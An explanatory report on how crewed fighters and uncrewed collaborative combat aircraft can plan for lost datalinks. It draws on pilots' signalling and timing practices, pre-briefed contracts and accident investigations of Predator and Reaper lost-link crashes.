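# Planning for lost communications with autonomous military aircraft: pre-briefed signals, fallback plans and limits on autonomous behaviour

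## What a lost datalink does to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies itself and takes its tasks from a crewed aircraft or a control station. The US Air Force intends to fly CCAs alongside its fighters from around the end of the decade, with the fighter pilot acting as flight lead, the pilot who commands a formation. The pilot and the CCAs will exchange orders and reports over a datalink, a radio connection that carries data between aircraft or between an aircraft and the ground. This link can fail for ordinary reasons, and an opponent has a strong incentive to disrupt it. Planning for lost communications means deciding before take-off what each aircraft will do if the link fails.

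"Comm-out" is the condition in which voice radio and datalinks are both unavailable, whatever the cause. "Lost link" is the narrower condition in which an uncrewed aircraft has lost its command connection and its software has entered a state meant for that event. Andrew Metrick, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stated the planning assumption that in places communications "are going to break and fail" (quoted in Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*).

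### What the link carries

The datalink hardware can be modest. StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests* reports that on 21 October 2025 an F-22 fighter commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA in tests, through a software-defined radio on each aircraft. The messages sent over the link matter more than the radios. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* describes a later test with an F-35, in which the pilot sent tasks such as moving to a waypoint or starting a manoeuvre. Software on the MQ-20 flew the aircraft to carry out each task, and the MQ-20 sent back track data, meaning the positions and movements of other aircraft.

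Aircraft working as a team need to exchange more than orders and tracks. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), a study for the Mitchell Institute, a US airpower think tank, lists acknowledgements, requests for permission, requests for information and suggested courses of action. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, also wanted a teammate to be able to answer "unable" and give a reason. The traffic falls roughly into five kinds.

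| Traffic | Main direction | What is missing once it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fighter to CCA | The CCA has only its last task, and the pilot cannot correct it |
| Consent | Request from the CCA, answer from the pilot | No new permission can arrive, and the pilot cannot withdraw an old one |
| Position | Both ways | Each side has a last known position and a prediction |
| Sensor picture | Both ways | The pilot loses what the CCA detects, and the CCA loses what the rest of the force detects |
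| Health | CCA to fighter | The pilot does not learn of low fuel, a fault, damage or a crash |

If the pilot sends "cancel" and the link drops before an acknowledgement comes back, the pilot can't tell whether the order or the acknowledgement was lost. Having the CCA wait for a receipt of its acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because the receipt can also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and they have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. An agreement made on the ground, while communication is still reliable, avoids the problem in the situations it covers.

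### Three aircraft at 14:20

In a hypothetical flight, a fighter leads two collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Aircraft A flies 40 km ahead and searches with its sensors. Aircraft B flies 5 km to the side and carries missiles. All three travel at 250 metres per second, or 900 km/h. The team has an action planned for 14:30, but the link drops at 14:20.

Each aircraft will cover 150 km in those ten minutes. The fighter needs 160 seconds to reach A's last reported position, so by 14:22:40 the pilot is flying through air that A searched before the break and has no newer information about it. If the pilot doesn't know what A does when it loses the link, the pilot can only place A somewhere within a circle around that position. The circle's radius grows by 250 metres every second, reaching 15 km after one minute and 150 km by 14:30.

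Some points in the circle are dangerous. If A turned straight back immediately, it and the fighter would close at 500 metres per second and could meet after about 80 seconds, ignoring the time A takes to turn. B is already only 20 seconds' flying away. If everyone has agreed beforehand that A will hold its heading, speed and height for a stated time, the circle shrinks to a small patch whose size depends on navigation error and wind. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing A's plan, and a briefing can remove that uncertainty without any radio contact.

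A's software also receives nothing to show whether the fighter is still heading for the 14:30 action, has turned for home or has been shot down.

### Four reasons for silence

In the first second, most causes of a dead link look alike from the cockpit. They call for different responses.

Equipment failure usually affects one aircraft. If A's radio breaks, the fighter and B can still communicate, and B may be able to relay messages to A if its radio can reach A by another channel.

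Terrain and distance can break a link because tactical radios mostly need a clear line between antennas. The curve of the Earth sets the maximum range, which in kilometres is approximately 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two antenna heights in metres. For two aircraft at 9,000 metres the limit is about 780 km, so distance cannot explain a break between the fighter and A at that height. At 150 metres it is about 100 km over flat ground, and a single ridge can make it much shorter. The link often returns once one of the aircraft climbs. Satellites can relay signals beyond the horizon, and the F-35 test used a network of them in low Earth orbit. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the network as designed to protect against jamming, interference and network degradation, but reports no results from a jammed flight.

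Jamming overwhelms the signal with noise at the receiver, so it may affect only one direction of a link. A jammer close to A may stop A from receiving the fighter's signals while the fighter still receives A's. The opponent also chooses when to jam, and an obvious time is a minute or two before a planned attack. Spoofing, which replaces a true signal with a false one, is worse in one respect, because the link may appear to work normally throughout.

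The flight lead can also have the formation switch off its radios on purpose, because an enemy can detect their transmissions. This is the only cause of silence whose start the planner knows in advance, and the only one that doesn't mean something has gone wrong. A CCA programmed to treat every silence as a failure might turn for home when the pilot wanted it to stay hidden and continue the mission.

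### Neither a remotely piloted aircraft nor a missile

Older military drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper have a crew on the ground who fly the aircraft and operate its sensors through the link. If the link is lost, the crew can no longer fly the aircraft, and it follows a fixed lost-link routine. The crew of a CCA does less. According to the defence publisher Janes, operators of the YFQ-44A, a CCA built by the US company Anduril, load a mission plan, start an automatic taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight.

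Penney defined control of a CCA as the kind of command authority a flight lead holds over a formation. It excludes moving the control surfaces, setting the engine or managing the sensors. She described a scale of orders from directive to descriptive. Directive orders are exact, such as an immediate hard turn, and are much like those a lead gives a new wingman. Descriptive orders state an objective and leave the method to the teammate. If the link is lost, the lead can no longer give either kind, though a good descriptive order given beforehand may remain useful for a while.

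Shield AI (2026), a company competing to supply the software for uncrewed aircraft, distinguishes platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy, from mission autonomy, which makes the tactical decisions. Losing the datalink should not affect platform autonomy, but mission autonomy has to continue with older information and cannot get new instructions. Shield AI says its own product works where "the datalink goes dark", but this is a vendor's claim and comes with no test figures.

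A CCA also differs from a missile in that it can wait, change task and come home, whereas a missile flies once, for minutes at most, after somebody has decided to launch it at a target. General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay in November 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had checked the data connection between aircraft and weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. In a February test, the same type flew for more than four hours on commands from the ground, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). A CCA that loses its link early in a sortie may therefore have hours of fuel left and live missiles aboard, which is why US weapons policy bears on the fallback plan.

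### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

The Air Force has two designs in production. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A that October; a crash in early 2026 interrupted testing of the YFQ-42A, which has since resumed, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). The service awarded production contracts in June 2026, and the production versions drop the Y from their names. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It has since set a target of 500 by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of about 1,000.

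The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframes, and that software will determine much of what a CCA does after losing its link. Six companies may compete to supply it, three of them have started work, and the service plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. Squadrons are learning to operate the aircraft before the Air Force has chosen the software that will carry out their fallback plans. Military Times reports that the Air Force may license software from any of the six companies over the next six years, so a plan written around how one supplier's software behaves might not work with another's.

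In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone from the cockpit through waypoints, patrol patterns and simulated engagements. The two aircraft exchanged messages in what Air Force Times calls a continuous command loop. In the F-35 test that followed, the fighter stayed on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, which cites a company statement of 27 May. In June Airforce Technology reported that the drone flew for 3.5 hours and that the pilot sent commands from a tablet in the parked fighter. Over the summer both CCA types flew alongside crewed fighters, but those fighters did not control them, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

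In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A drone in flight. The two aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air, and the pilot then sent the drone an updated mission plan by datalink, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026). According to the Air Force account summarised in Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026), the drone's software carried out the pilot's broad directives by performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed, or whose autonomy software it used.

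The drone accepted a new mission plan in flight, so a pilot could presumably also change its fallback plan for a lost link on the way to the target, provided the link lasts that long. Otherwise, these flights only show how the drone performs with a working link. Tom's Hardware notes in *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* that the Air Force still has to find out how the drone performs under electronic interference and how it carries on when instructions stop arriving.

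Nobody has settled how many CCA one pilot will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, gives past proposals of three to eight per fighter and quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, on the mental load that already overwhelms operators. A pilot who lost contact with eight drones through jamming would have to keep track of eight growing circles, which is a reason to keep fallback plans short enough to remember. The Navy and Marine Corps also have CCA programmes, and the Navy flew an autonomy demonstration off California on 11 December 2025 (NAVAIR, *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, 2026). The three services want their operators to be able to hand drones to one another in flight, so a drone's new controller will also need to know its fallback plan.

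### The case for "comm-out" contracts

In military flying, a contract is an agreement made before flight on what each member will do in a given situation without being told. In 2022, Penney recommended that the Air Force develop "comm-out" contracts for CCA and prioritize links that are hard to break.

She reasoned that because pilots control CCA through networks, they will struggle to control them at all without communication. She saw little new in this, since crewed formations have the same weakness and already have ways to handle it. In one of her examples, a pilot does a wing rock, rolling the aircraft from side to side as a visible signal to rejoin the formation. In the other, a cue switches everyone to an alternate plan that they briefed before flight, and precise timing keeps their actions coordinated.

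In the second example, nobody gives orders once the alternate plan begins, but Penney held that a degree of control remains. The mission objective, the rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom to use force), the special instructions issued with the day's air operations and the lead's own briefing all limit what a wingman may do. A CCA that stayed inside the same limits would still be meaningfully under command. Penney added that the humans must understand the limits of the CCA's autonomy and write a plan it can realistically carry out.

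This is an experienced pilot's argument from analogy, and no trial supports it. Her own study gives a reason for caution, citing a joint Air Force and MIT programme on the tendency of machine-learning software to fail badly when conditions differ from those in training. When something happens that the briefing didn't cover, a good human wingman can often guess correctly what the lead would want. A CCA may have no comparable ability, so its contract has to spell out more.

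Distance also weakens the analogy. From A, 40 km ahead, an F-22's 13.6-metre wingspan would cover little more than one arcminute, about the limit of normal eyesight, so a wing rock would convey nothing. Of Penney's two examples, only the timed plan could work for A at 14:20, and only if A could detect the cue to start it without the link. The loss of signal could itself be that cue.

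## How human crews fly and fight without radios

When crews cannot use the radio, or choose not to, they replace speech with visual signals that have standard meanings, actions timed by the clock, and a shared understanding, reached before take-off, of what the mission is for. Visual signals work only when the aircraft are close together. Timing and shared intent work at any distance, so they suit a team spread over 40 km, but crews cannot use them to pass on new information.

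### Signals between cockpits

The standard signals are in the U.S. Air Force's *Aircrew Quick Reference to Aircraft Cockpit and Formation Flight Signals* (2018), a 20-page pamphlet numbered 11-205 that was still in force in 2026. The service's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (April 2026) requires F-16 pilots to use it, and Air Education and Training Command's *T-7 Operations Procedures* (2026) requires the same of pilots of the new T-7 trainer.

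Many of the signals have two parts, a preparatory signal that shows the wingman what is about to happen and an execution signal that means "now". To extend the speed brakes, which are panels that slow the aircraft, the lead opens and closes the fingers and thumb like a biting mouth. The wingman nods to show understanding. The lead then nods, and both pilots extend the brakes together. If the lead braked without warning, a wingman a few metres away could overrun the lead.

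At take-off, the lead pilot puts their head back against the headrest as a warning, then nods to signal brake release. Once both jets are rolling straight, a second nod is the signal to light the afterburners. To hand over the lead in flight, the lead pilot points forward several times and holds up fingers to show the position number of the pilot who is to take over. That pilot nods to acknowledge. Under the T-7 rules, the change takes effect at the acknowledgement, so both pilots know when command has passed.

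Pilots also signal numbers by hand. Vertical fingers stand for one to five, horizontal fingers for six to nine and a closed fist for zero, and the pilot drops the hand out of sight between digits. A pilot with 6,300 pounds of fuel shows one horizontal finger, hides the hand, then shows three vertical ones. Pilots flying different types of aircraft signal minutes of fuel instead, because the same weight of fuel lasts longer in one jet than in another. One finger means 10 to 19 minutes and five mean more than 50.

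In a larger formation, each pilot passes the signal to the next, and the lead has to allow time for it to reach the last aircraft. When three or four aircraft fly in the wider tactical formations, Air Education and Training Command limits a lead's visual signals to that lead's own element, usually a pair, unless the briefing extended them to everyone.

A pilot with a failed system and no radio uses a finger code called HEFOE, for hydraulic, electrical, fuel, oxygen and engine. The pilot holds a clenched fist at the top of the canopy, then shows one finger for hydraulic, two for electrical, and so on. The other pilot repeats the signal back. If the other pilot sees the fist but can't make out the fingers, they assume that at least one system has failed and proceed with caution.

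The pamphlet's daytime formation section has 25 entries, on subjects such as take-off, spacing, fuel, landing gear and radio channels. None is a signal for assigning a target, ordering an attack or telling a wingman to hold fire. Units can add their own signals, and F-16 pilots may use those in local procedures, but a silent formation has to get most of its tactics from the briefing.

### What a wing rock means

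Rocking the wings is visible from much further away than a hand signal and has many meanings. The first five below come from the U.S. Air Force pamphlet and the other five from the Air Force manual for the F-16.

| Who rocks the wings, and where | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A pilot in formation, with rapid, shallow rolls | Attention |
| A pilot in formation, slowly | Close up or re-form |
| An interceptor in front of another aircraft, usually to its left | Follow me |
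| An aircraft flying along the side of the runway, 1,000 feet above the field | My radio is out and I want to land |
| An aircraft flying parallel to the runway with its tail hook down | I need the arresting cable at the approach end |
| A member of the formation, seen by an approaching aircraft with no radio | You may join |
| An aircraft passing the tower of a practice range, then turning with the traffic | My radio is out |
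| An aircraft making the same pass, then turning against the traffic | My radio is out and I have an emergency |
| An escort overtaking an aircraft with no radio on its landing approach | Go around |
| The front-seat pilot of a two-seat F-16 whose intercom has failed | I am taking control |

Only the first two differ in the movement itself, and the pamphlet sets no bank angle or rate for either, so a wingman has to judge what counts as slow. In the other cases, the meaning depends on the aircraft's position, what it has just done, or what it does next. On the practice range, the observer can't tell until the turn begins whether an aircraft with a broken radio also has an emergency. Pilots rarely confuse these signals because they already know whether they are joining a formation or watching a runway. Software would need the same information to interpret them.

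Hand signals can also be ambiguous without context. A fist at the top of the canopy opens the HEFOE code. The same fist pumped several times is the preparatory signal for dropping external stores, and with the thumb pointing down and the arm moving rapidly it means "I must land immediately". The pamphlet warns against confusing this last signal with the one for lowering the landing gear. It explains that pilots don't generally use the gear signal at altitude, so altitude helps to tell the two apart.

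### Missed and misread signals

The Air Force warns in the pamphlet that sun angle or glint on the canopy can make it impossible to give a signal or acknowledge one. Dark helmets and grey or green gloves are hard to see, so pilots should signal near the top of the canopy. The Air Force also advises crews to go back to the radio, if the situation permits, when time is critical or the signals are causing confusion, but a crew under jamming may not have that option.

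Range is a tighter limit on hand signals. A finger about 2 cm wide shrinks to the one-arcminute limit of eyesight at about 70 metres. Beyond that, a pilot can't reliably count fingers even in perfect light. Helicopters' rotors keep them too far apart for hand signals. In Naval Air Training Command's *Flight Training Instruction, Formation Flight, TH-73A* (2022), a crew that has lost its radio pulls level with the other helicopter and changes its exterior lights to a pattern agreed in the briefing. The other crew usually acknowledges by setting its own lights the same way.

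Crews also need a rule for when a signal gets no answer. *Visual Signals*, a page from a Navy training manual on flying the Air Force's T-38 jet, says that a lead who gets no acknowledgement should treat that as a request for clarification, and repeat the signal or make a radio call. A wingman who finds a signal unclear should not acknowledge it, and should hold position until the lead clarifies.

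This doesn't solve the two generals' problem, since the lead may miss a nod, but a missed message is usually harmless because the wingman stays in position. The manual also accepts a change of formation position as an acknowledgement. At close range the lead can watch the wingman carry out the order, which is better evidence than a nod, but the lead can't do this with an aircraft 40 km away.

Repeating a signal can also be dangerous, as the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 showed. The first wave of 183 aircraft approached Hawaii in radio silence. Its commander, Mitsuo Fuchida, had two plans and would signal his choice with flares. One flare meant that they had achieved surprise and the slow torpedo bombers would attack first. Two flares meant that the defenders were alert and the dive bombers would go first to suppress the guns.

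By Fuchida's later account, he fired one flare, saw no reaction from some of the fighters, and fired another. The leader of the dive bombers counted two and started the other plan, so the dive bombers and torpedo bombers attacked at almost the same time. The mistake did the attackers little harm because the defenders really were surprised. But Fuchida had roughly followed the T-38 rule for a lead, and it went wrong because his repeated signal was the same as the signal for the other plan. A planner who allows repetition has to choose signals whose meaning doesn't change when they are repeated.

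### Acting by the clock

Crews can follow a timed plan without any signal once they all have the same time. The "time hack", in which crews set their watches together, is the first item in the briefing guides for the F-16 and the T-7. During radio-silent flying, T-7 crews change radio channels as briefed instead of waiting for the lead to call each change.

Naval Air Training Command teaches the general method under the name "automatic switch". The briefing ties each frequency change to a time, a place or an action. For example, every crew changes channel when the formation reaches a certain point on the map, without an announcement. According to the instruction, this takes more detailed planning and depends on every crew taking good notes and paying attention in flight. The lead normally assumes that everyone has switched. The briefing also states whether crews will check in after each change,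 so they know whether silence on the new channel is normal.

The three triggers fail in different ways. A set time prompts every crew to act, even one that is running late. A set place ties the action to progress along the route, but two aircraft may reach it at different moments. An action by another aircraft synchronises the two only if the second crew can see it.

The faster an aircraft flies, the further a timing error puts it out of place. At the 250 metres per second of the example flight, a watch that is four seconds wrong causes an error of 1 km. Weather matters more, since an unforecast headwind of 10 metres per second between 14:20 and 14:30 would leave an aircraft 6 km short, or about 25 seconds late, unless the pilot sped up. The plan has to leave pilots enough spare speed and fuel to make this correction. It also needs a latest acceptable time, after which a crew drops the action,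 because the crew can't ask whether the others have gone ahead.

### Losing sight of the lead

Pilots agree on lost-wingman procedures in advance because a wingman flying close to the lead in cloud may suddenly lose sight of it, with no time to talk. In straight flight, an F-16 wingman in a formation of two or three turns away at 15 degrees of bank for 15 seconds, then resumes the original heading. The wingman also reports by radio, but starts the turn without waiting for the lead to reply with its attitude, heading, altitude and airspeed.

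In a formation of four, the fourth pilot flies beyond the third and follows a different rule. Number 4 can't immediately tell whether number 3 still sees the lead, so the U.S. Air Force has number 4 assume that number 3 has lost sight too and is about to turn. Number 4 then turns away at 30 degrees of bank for 30 seconds.

An aircraft turns at a rate of g × tan(bank angle) ÷ speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second, the third pilot's turn of 15 degrees of bank for 15 seconds changes the heading by about 9 degrees. If the pilot then turns back at the same bank, the aircraft ends up about 600 metres to the side of its old track. The fourth pilot's turn changes the heading by about 39 degrees and moves the aircraft nearly 5 km sideways. If both pilots turn, number 4 finishes more than 4 km outside number 3, even though neither knows what the other has seen.

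The procedure depends more on the radio when the formation is already turning. A wingman on the inside of the turn briefly reduces power and tells the lead to roll out, which the lead can't hear if the radios have failed. Afterwards, each separated wingman needs a new clearance from air traffic control and the lead's permission to rejoin. Air Education and Training Command also requires a wingman who has lost both sight of the lead and radio contact to set the transponder to 7600, the code for radio failure, and continue with the previous clearance.

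An F-16 pilot in a looser formation who loses sight of another aircraft calls "blind" and gives an altitude. If no timely answer comes, the pilot turns away from the other aircraft's last known position, and climbs or descends if necessary, without first having to work out whether the radio has failed.

### Silence by choice

Navies practise deliberate silence, which they call emission control. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Drill Emission Control Main Battery* defines its aim as carrying out the mission while making it harder for the enemy to find, track and target the force. A force under emission control has a poorer picture of its surroundings without radar, and fewer ways to communicate.

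A carrier can launch aircraft with very little speech because the deck crew works by hand signals. The pilot salutes to tell the catapult officer that the aircraft is ready. *Flight Deck Procedures*, from a Navy text on carrier qualification, instructs pilots to keep both hands below the canopy rails until they salute, since any gesture above the rails may look like a salute. To stop the launch, the pilot calls "suspend" on the radio and shakes their head at the same time, so the message doesn't depend on the radio alone. The pilot then keeps the engine at high power until the catapult officer walks in front of the aircraft and signals to throttle back. The officer would not stand there if the catapult could still fire, so this assures the pilot more than a gesture alone would.

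Crews use light signals for landing and refuelling. In naval "zip-lip" operations, the landing signal officer flashes green lights on the ship's optical landing aid to clear an approaching pilot to continue, and later flashes mean "add power". Tanker and receiver crews meet at a place, height and time set beforehand. On tankers that trail a hose, a red light tells the receiver to stay clear, amber means ready for contact and green means fuel is flowing. Crews need only a few signals because the procedure already fixes everything else.

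### Orders for crews out of contact

A single broken radio usually ends a peacetime sortie. An F-16 pilot in close formation signals the problem to another pilot, who leads the way home. A pilot further out tries to rejoin at about 500 feet from another aircraft and keeps clear until someone rocks their wings. If the briefing provided for it, the pilot can instead wait at a rendezvous point. If nobody arrives before the pilot reaches "bingo" fuel, the amount needed to get home with a reserve, the pilot leaves alone. During missile or air-to-air gunnery firing, the U.S. Air Force forbids an aircraft to fire without two-way radio contact, and a pilot whose radio fails must make the weapons safe.

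Civil flying has a fuller version of the same idea. Under US rules, a pilot whose radio fails in cloud flies the last route that controllers assigned. If they assigned none, the pilot flies the route they said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan. On each leg, the pilot flies at the highest of the assigned altitude, the expected altitude and the minimum safe altitude for instrument flight. This lets controllers predict the flight and move other aircraft out of the way without speaking to the pilot.

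In war, lost-communication instructions belong in the special instructions that accompany the daily air tasking order, the document that assigns missions to units. A silent aircraft must return past its own side's air defences, so these instructions can include the routes, heights and times at which friendly forces will expect it. The formation's briefing adds the local detail. The T-7 briefing guides include radio-silent procedures, communications jamming, codewords, signals for use without communications, an alternate plan for a degraded situation and a rendezvous point for crews who lose contact with each other. F-16 flight leads must establish and brief each member's contracts, and debrief them after landing.

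Whole units can also lose contact with headquarters. The US Air Force's 23rd Wing trained for this in Exercise Mosaic Tiger 26-1, from 12 to 21 November 2025. Moody Air Force Base's *Mosaic Tiger 26-1 kicks off* (2025) describes operations at two bases and a weapons range across Florida and Georgia, in a scenario that included degraded communications. The base's *Airmen showcase mission command during Mosaic Tiger 26-1* reports that wing staff ran the air tasking order from an operations centre in a container.

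Lieutenant Colonel David Pool, who commanded the force element, said, "When comm goes down, nothing changes for me." The plan for a communications failure had two stages. Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Frey, director of operations of an A-10 attack squadron, said the tasking order reached 72 hours ahead, so his crews could fall back on it for three days. After that, the unit would switch to broader orders that gave only the intent, and would coordinate directly with neighbouring units. Crews would also rely on timelines from their briefings and the commander's last known intent.

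Air Force Times' *Air Force practices operating from cut off bases in fierce future war* (2025) reports this as something airmen practised. The wing's own account, Moody Air Force Base's *Moody AFB demonstrates airpower sustainment without communication during Mosaic Tiger 26-1*, says only that leaders "discussed" how they would keep flying in a hypothetical outage, although its title says "demonstrates". Neither account describes crews flying for three days without new direction, so the exercise is evidence of how the wing plans for an outage but not of how well the plan works.

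The two stages are still a useful pattern. Detailed orders go out of date as targets move and other units change their plans, so the wing sets a time limit on them and prepares less specific orders to follow afterwards. A formation might need to make the same switch after only a few minutes.

### Training, judgement and eyesight

Crew briefings leave much unsaid. T-7 briefers may say only "standard" for anything that every participant already understands. This works because the pilots have taken similar courses, practised the same procedures and know each other's limits. F-16 flight leads must avoid giving wingmen tasks beyond their abilities, and a wingman who can't keep a contract must tell the lead immediately, which is much harder without a radio.

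The rules also leave gaps on purpose. The Air Force states in its F-16 and T-7 manuals that the procedures are no substitute for sound judgement, and it lets pilots take actions the manuals don't address if this makes the mission safer or more effective. When Pool said that nothing would change, he was relying on people who could apply the commander's intent to unforeseen events. The Mitchell Institute's proposal for similar contracts with uncrewed aircraft would have to provide that ability some other way, or limit the aircraft to situations that planners had anticipated.

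Even the best-trained crews can use only the signals they can see. The pamphlet's night section has only nine entries, mostly for emergencies, and pilots make several of the signals with a flashlight. F-16 leads must use the radio to direct a change of position at night or in cloud. If the radios fail after dark, a pilot in distress can still hand over the lead by moving a steady flashlight forward along the canopy rail. The night section has no signals for closing up, spreading out or moving to the other side of the lead, so crews who may need those changes should agree on the ground how to make them.

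## What remotely piloted aircraft do when the link drops, and how that has failed

A remotely piloted aircraft has nobody aboard to read a signal or remember a briefing, so when its link drops, it carries out a plan that its crew stored in it earlier. Published investigation reports on some of the failures describe the plan the aircraft held, who had sent it and where the aircraft went. These reports are the closest thing to field evidence on fallback plans for collaborative combat aircraft.

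### The stored routine

The Air Force calls the stored plan for its MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper the "emergency mission". It is a list of waypoints with altitudes, and some waypoints include a command, such as switching off a transmitter. Most large military drones follow roughly the routine below.

1. The aircraft stops receiving commands, and a timer runs out.
2. Its transponder, the device that answers air traffic radar, changes to a code for lost link.
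3. The aircraft turns towards the first waypoint and climbs or descends to the stored altitude. A climb also extends its line of sight to a ground antenna.
4. It follows the waypoints to a place where a crew can reach it, and circles there while they try to reconnect.
5. If nobody reconnects, it lands by itself if it can. Otherwise it comes down at a place that the planners chose.

CFI Notebook, a pilot-training site, lists a similar minimum for a lost-link plan: a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and termination points in case the aircraft can't be recovered. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, follows stored waypoints on ordinary missions too, so it switches from one stored route to another when the link drops.

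The link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which brings back video and instrument readings. On the MQ-9, only the loss of the uplink starts the emergency mission, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a crash on 6 May 2017. If only the downlink is lost, the aircraft still responds to commands, but the crew can't see what it is doing. The crew's emergency procedure is therefore to switch off the uplink, which starts the emergency mission.

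### Who loads the route

Two crews share an MQ-9 flight. A launch and recovery crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing through a ground antenna, and a mission crew, often in the United States, flies the rest by satellite. Each crew sends the aircraft its own emergency mission, and if the link drops, the aircraft flies the last one it received. As the flight progresses, the crew moves the entry waypoint forward so that the aircraft won't start by flying back to a place it has already left. If a pilot edits a waypoint's details in the ground control station, the aircraft keeps the old version until the pilot resends the plan.

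The pilot gets little confirmation that the emergency plan has reached the aircraft. The words "Emergency Mission Transmitting" appear briefly on one of the pilot's screens and nowhere on the sensor operator's side, and the checklist doesn't require the pilot to look for them. The message shows only that the ground station is sending the plan, so, as in the two generals' problem, the pilot doesn't learn whether it arrived.

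### A good plan for the wrong part of the flight

On 6 May 2017, a mission crew handed an MQ-9 to a recovery crew for landing at an undisclosed base in the Middle East. At 20:04 UTC the new pilot sent the recovery crew's emergency mission and said so aloud, and the message appeared on the screen. The aircraft never received the emergency mission, and the US Air Force report doesn't explain why. The pilot later edited an altitude in it without resending it, changed the entry point to waypoint one, and told the crew that the emergency mission was good.

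At 20:25, as the aircraft approached the runway, another MQ-9 on the ground was transmitting at high power and overpowered the downlink. Within a minute the crew switched off the uplink, as their procedure required. They expected the aircraft to stay near the airfield, but it climbed and flew away.

The aircraft was following the mission crew's plan, which began deep in the mission area. That crew had moved the entry point forward on the way home but had not deleted the waypoints behind the aircraft. The manufacturer reviewed the logs and found that the recovery pilot had changed the entry point to waypoint one without uploading a new plan. The change apparently applied to the old plan, in which waypoint one was far from the base.

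Two common practices then prevented both crews from recovering the aircraft. Mission crews routinely programmed the first waypoints to keep the aircraft's line-of-sight transmitters off, so nothing the recovery crew did with their antennas could restore the downlink. Recovery crews commonly shut down the satellite modem soon after handover, to free the mission crew for other work, so the mission crew could not take the aircraft back either. The aircraft did not have enough fuel to finish the route and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed, at a loss of $10.3 million.

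The crew wrongly assumed that the aircraft held the same plan as the ground station, and discovered the difference only when the aircraft turned the wrong way. The downlink had worked for 20 minutes after the upload failed, so the crew could have found the mismatch in that time if the aircraft had sent back a copy of its stored plan.

### A live link that looked dead

On 8 March 2016, a Predator correctly started its emergency mission, but the crew unknowingly cancelled it. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on the crash, the pilot's console froze at about 14:54 UTC as both halves of the link failed. At about 15:06 the crew transferred control to the sensor operator's console. Both halves of the link returned for a few seconds, and the display showed the aircraft heading south on its emergency route before the picture disappeared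 again.

Staff at a satellite station had muted the uplink, which forces an aircraft into its emergency mission. An instructor pilot who had joined the crew asked them to unmute it. When the uplink came back, the aircraft left its emergency route and turned to its earlier heading, but the downlink did not return. The sensor operator's zoom lever now acted as the throttle and was set to idle. With the engine idling, the autopilot had to descend to hold airspeed. The crew thought the aircraft was flying home, but it probably hit the ground at about 15:21.

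The operators wrongly assumed that they could not command an aircraft they could not see. Jamming may block only one direction of a CCA's link, so it can also leave the aircraft able to receive commands but unable to report back.

Muting the link would probably have saved this aircraft, but cutting a link close to the ground is dangerous. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an MQ-9 pilot who had the sensor operator cut the connection just as the aircraft left the runway. The MQ-9 rose no higher than 18 feet before it slammed back down, causing $16.1 million in damage. Investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause.

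### One fault that takes both the link and the plan

A fallback plan is of little use if the fault that breaks the link also damages the plan. The Predator's main flight computer selects antennas and runs the navigation and flight controls. On 7 January 2016 this computer began to fail on an aircraft over the same region, according to another US Air Force *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017). After the first warnings, the aircraft automatically loaded its emergency mission, which the failing computer probably corrupted. The computer then reset, the command link dropped, and the aircraft descended towards a false waypoint at a false altitude. The crew, who could still watch on video, cut the uplink as their checklist directed, but this left the aircraft with only the corrupted plan to follow. The investigator concluded that nobody could have recovered the aircraft.

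The same type of computer was the most likely cause of a crash in Turkey on 21 August 2017, according to the US Air Force's accident report. Air Force Times (2019) notes that the aircraft did not attempt its emergency mission. Its crew were still working on the lost link when radar controllers told them the aircraft had crashed.

Two weeks later, on 4 September, another Predator lost its link about a minute after a new crew took over. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* reports that the crew asked radar operators and a nearby fighter to look for it around its last position and along its emergency route. The US Air Force investigation records no definite sighting or wreckage, so nobody knows whether the aircraft started flying that route.

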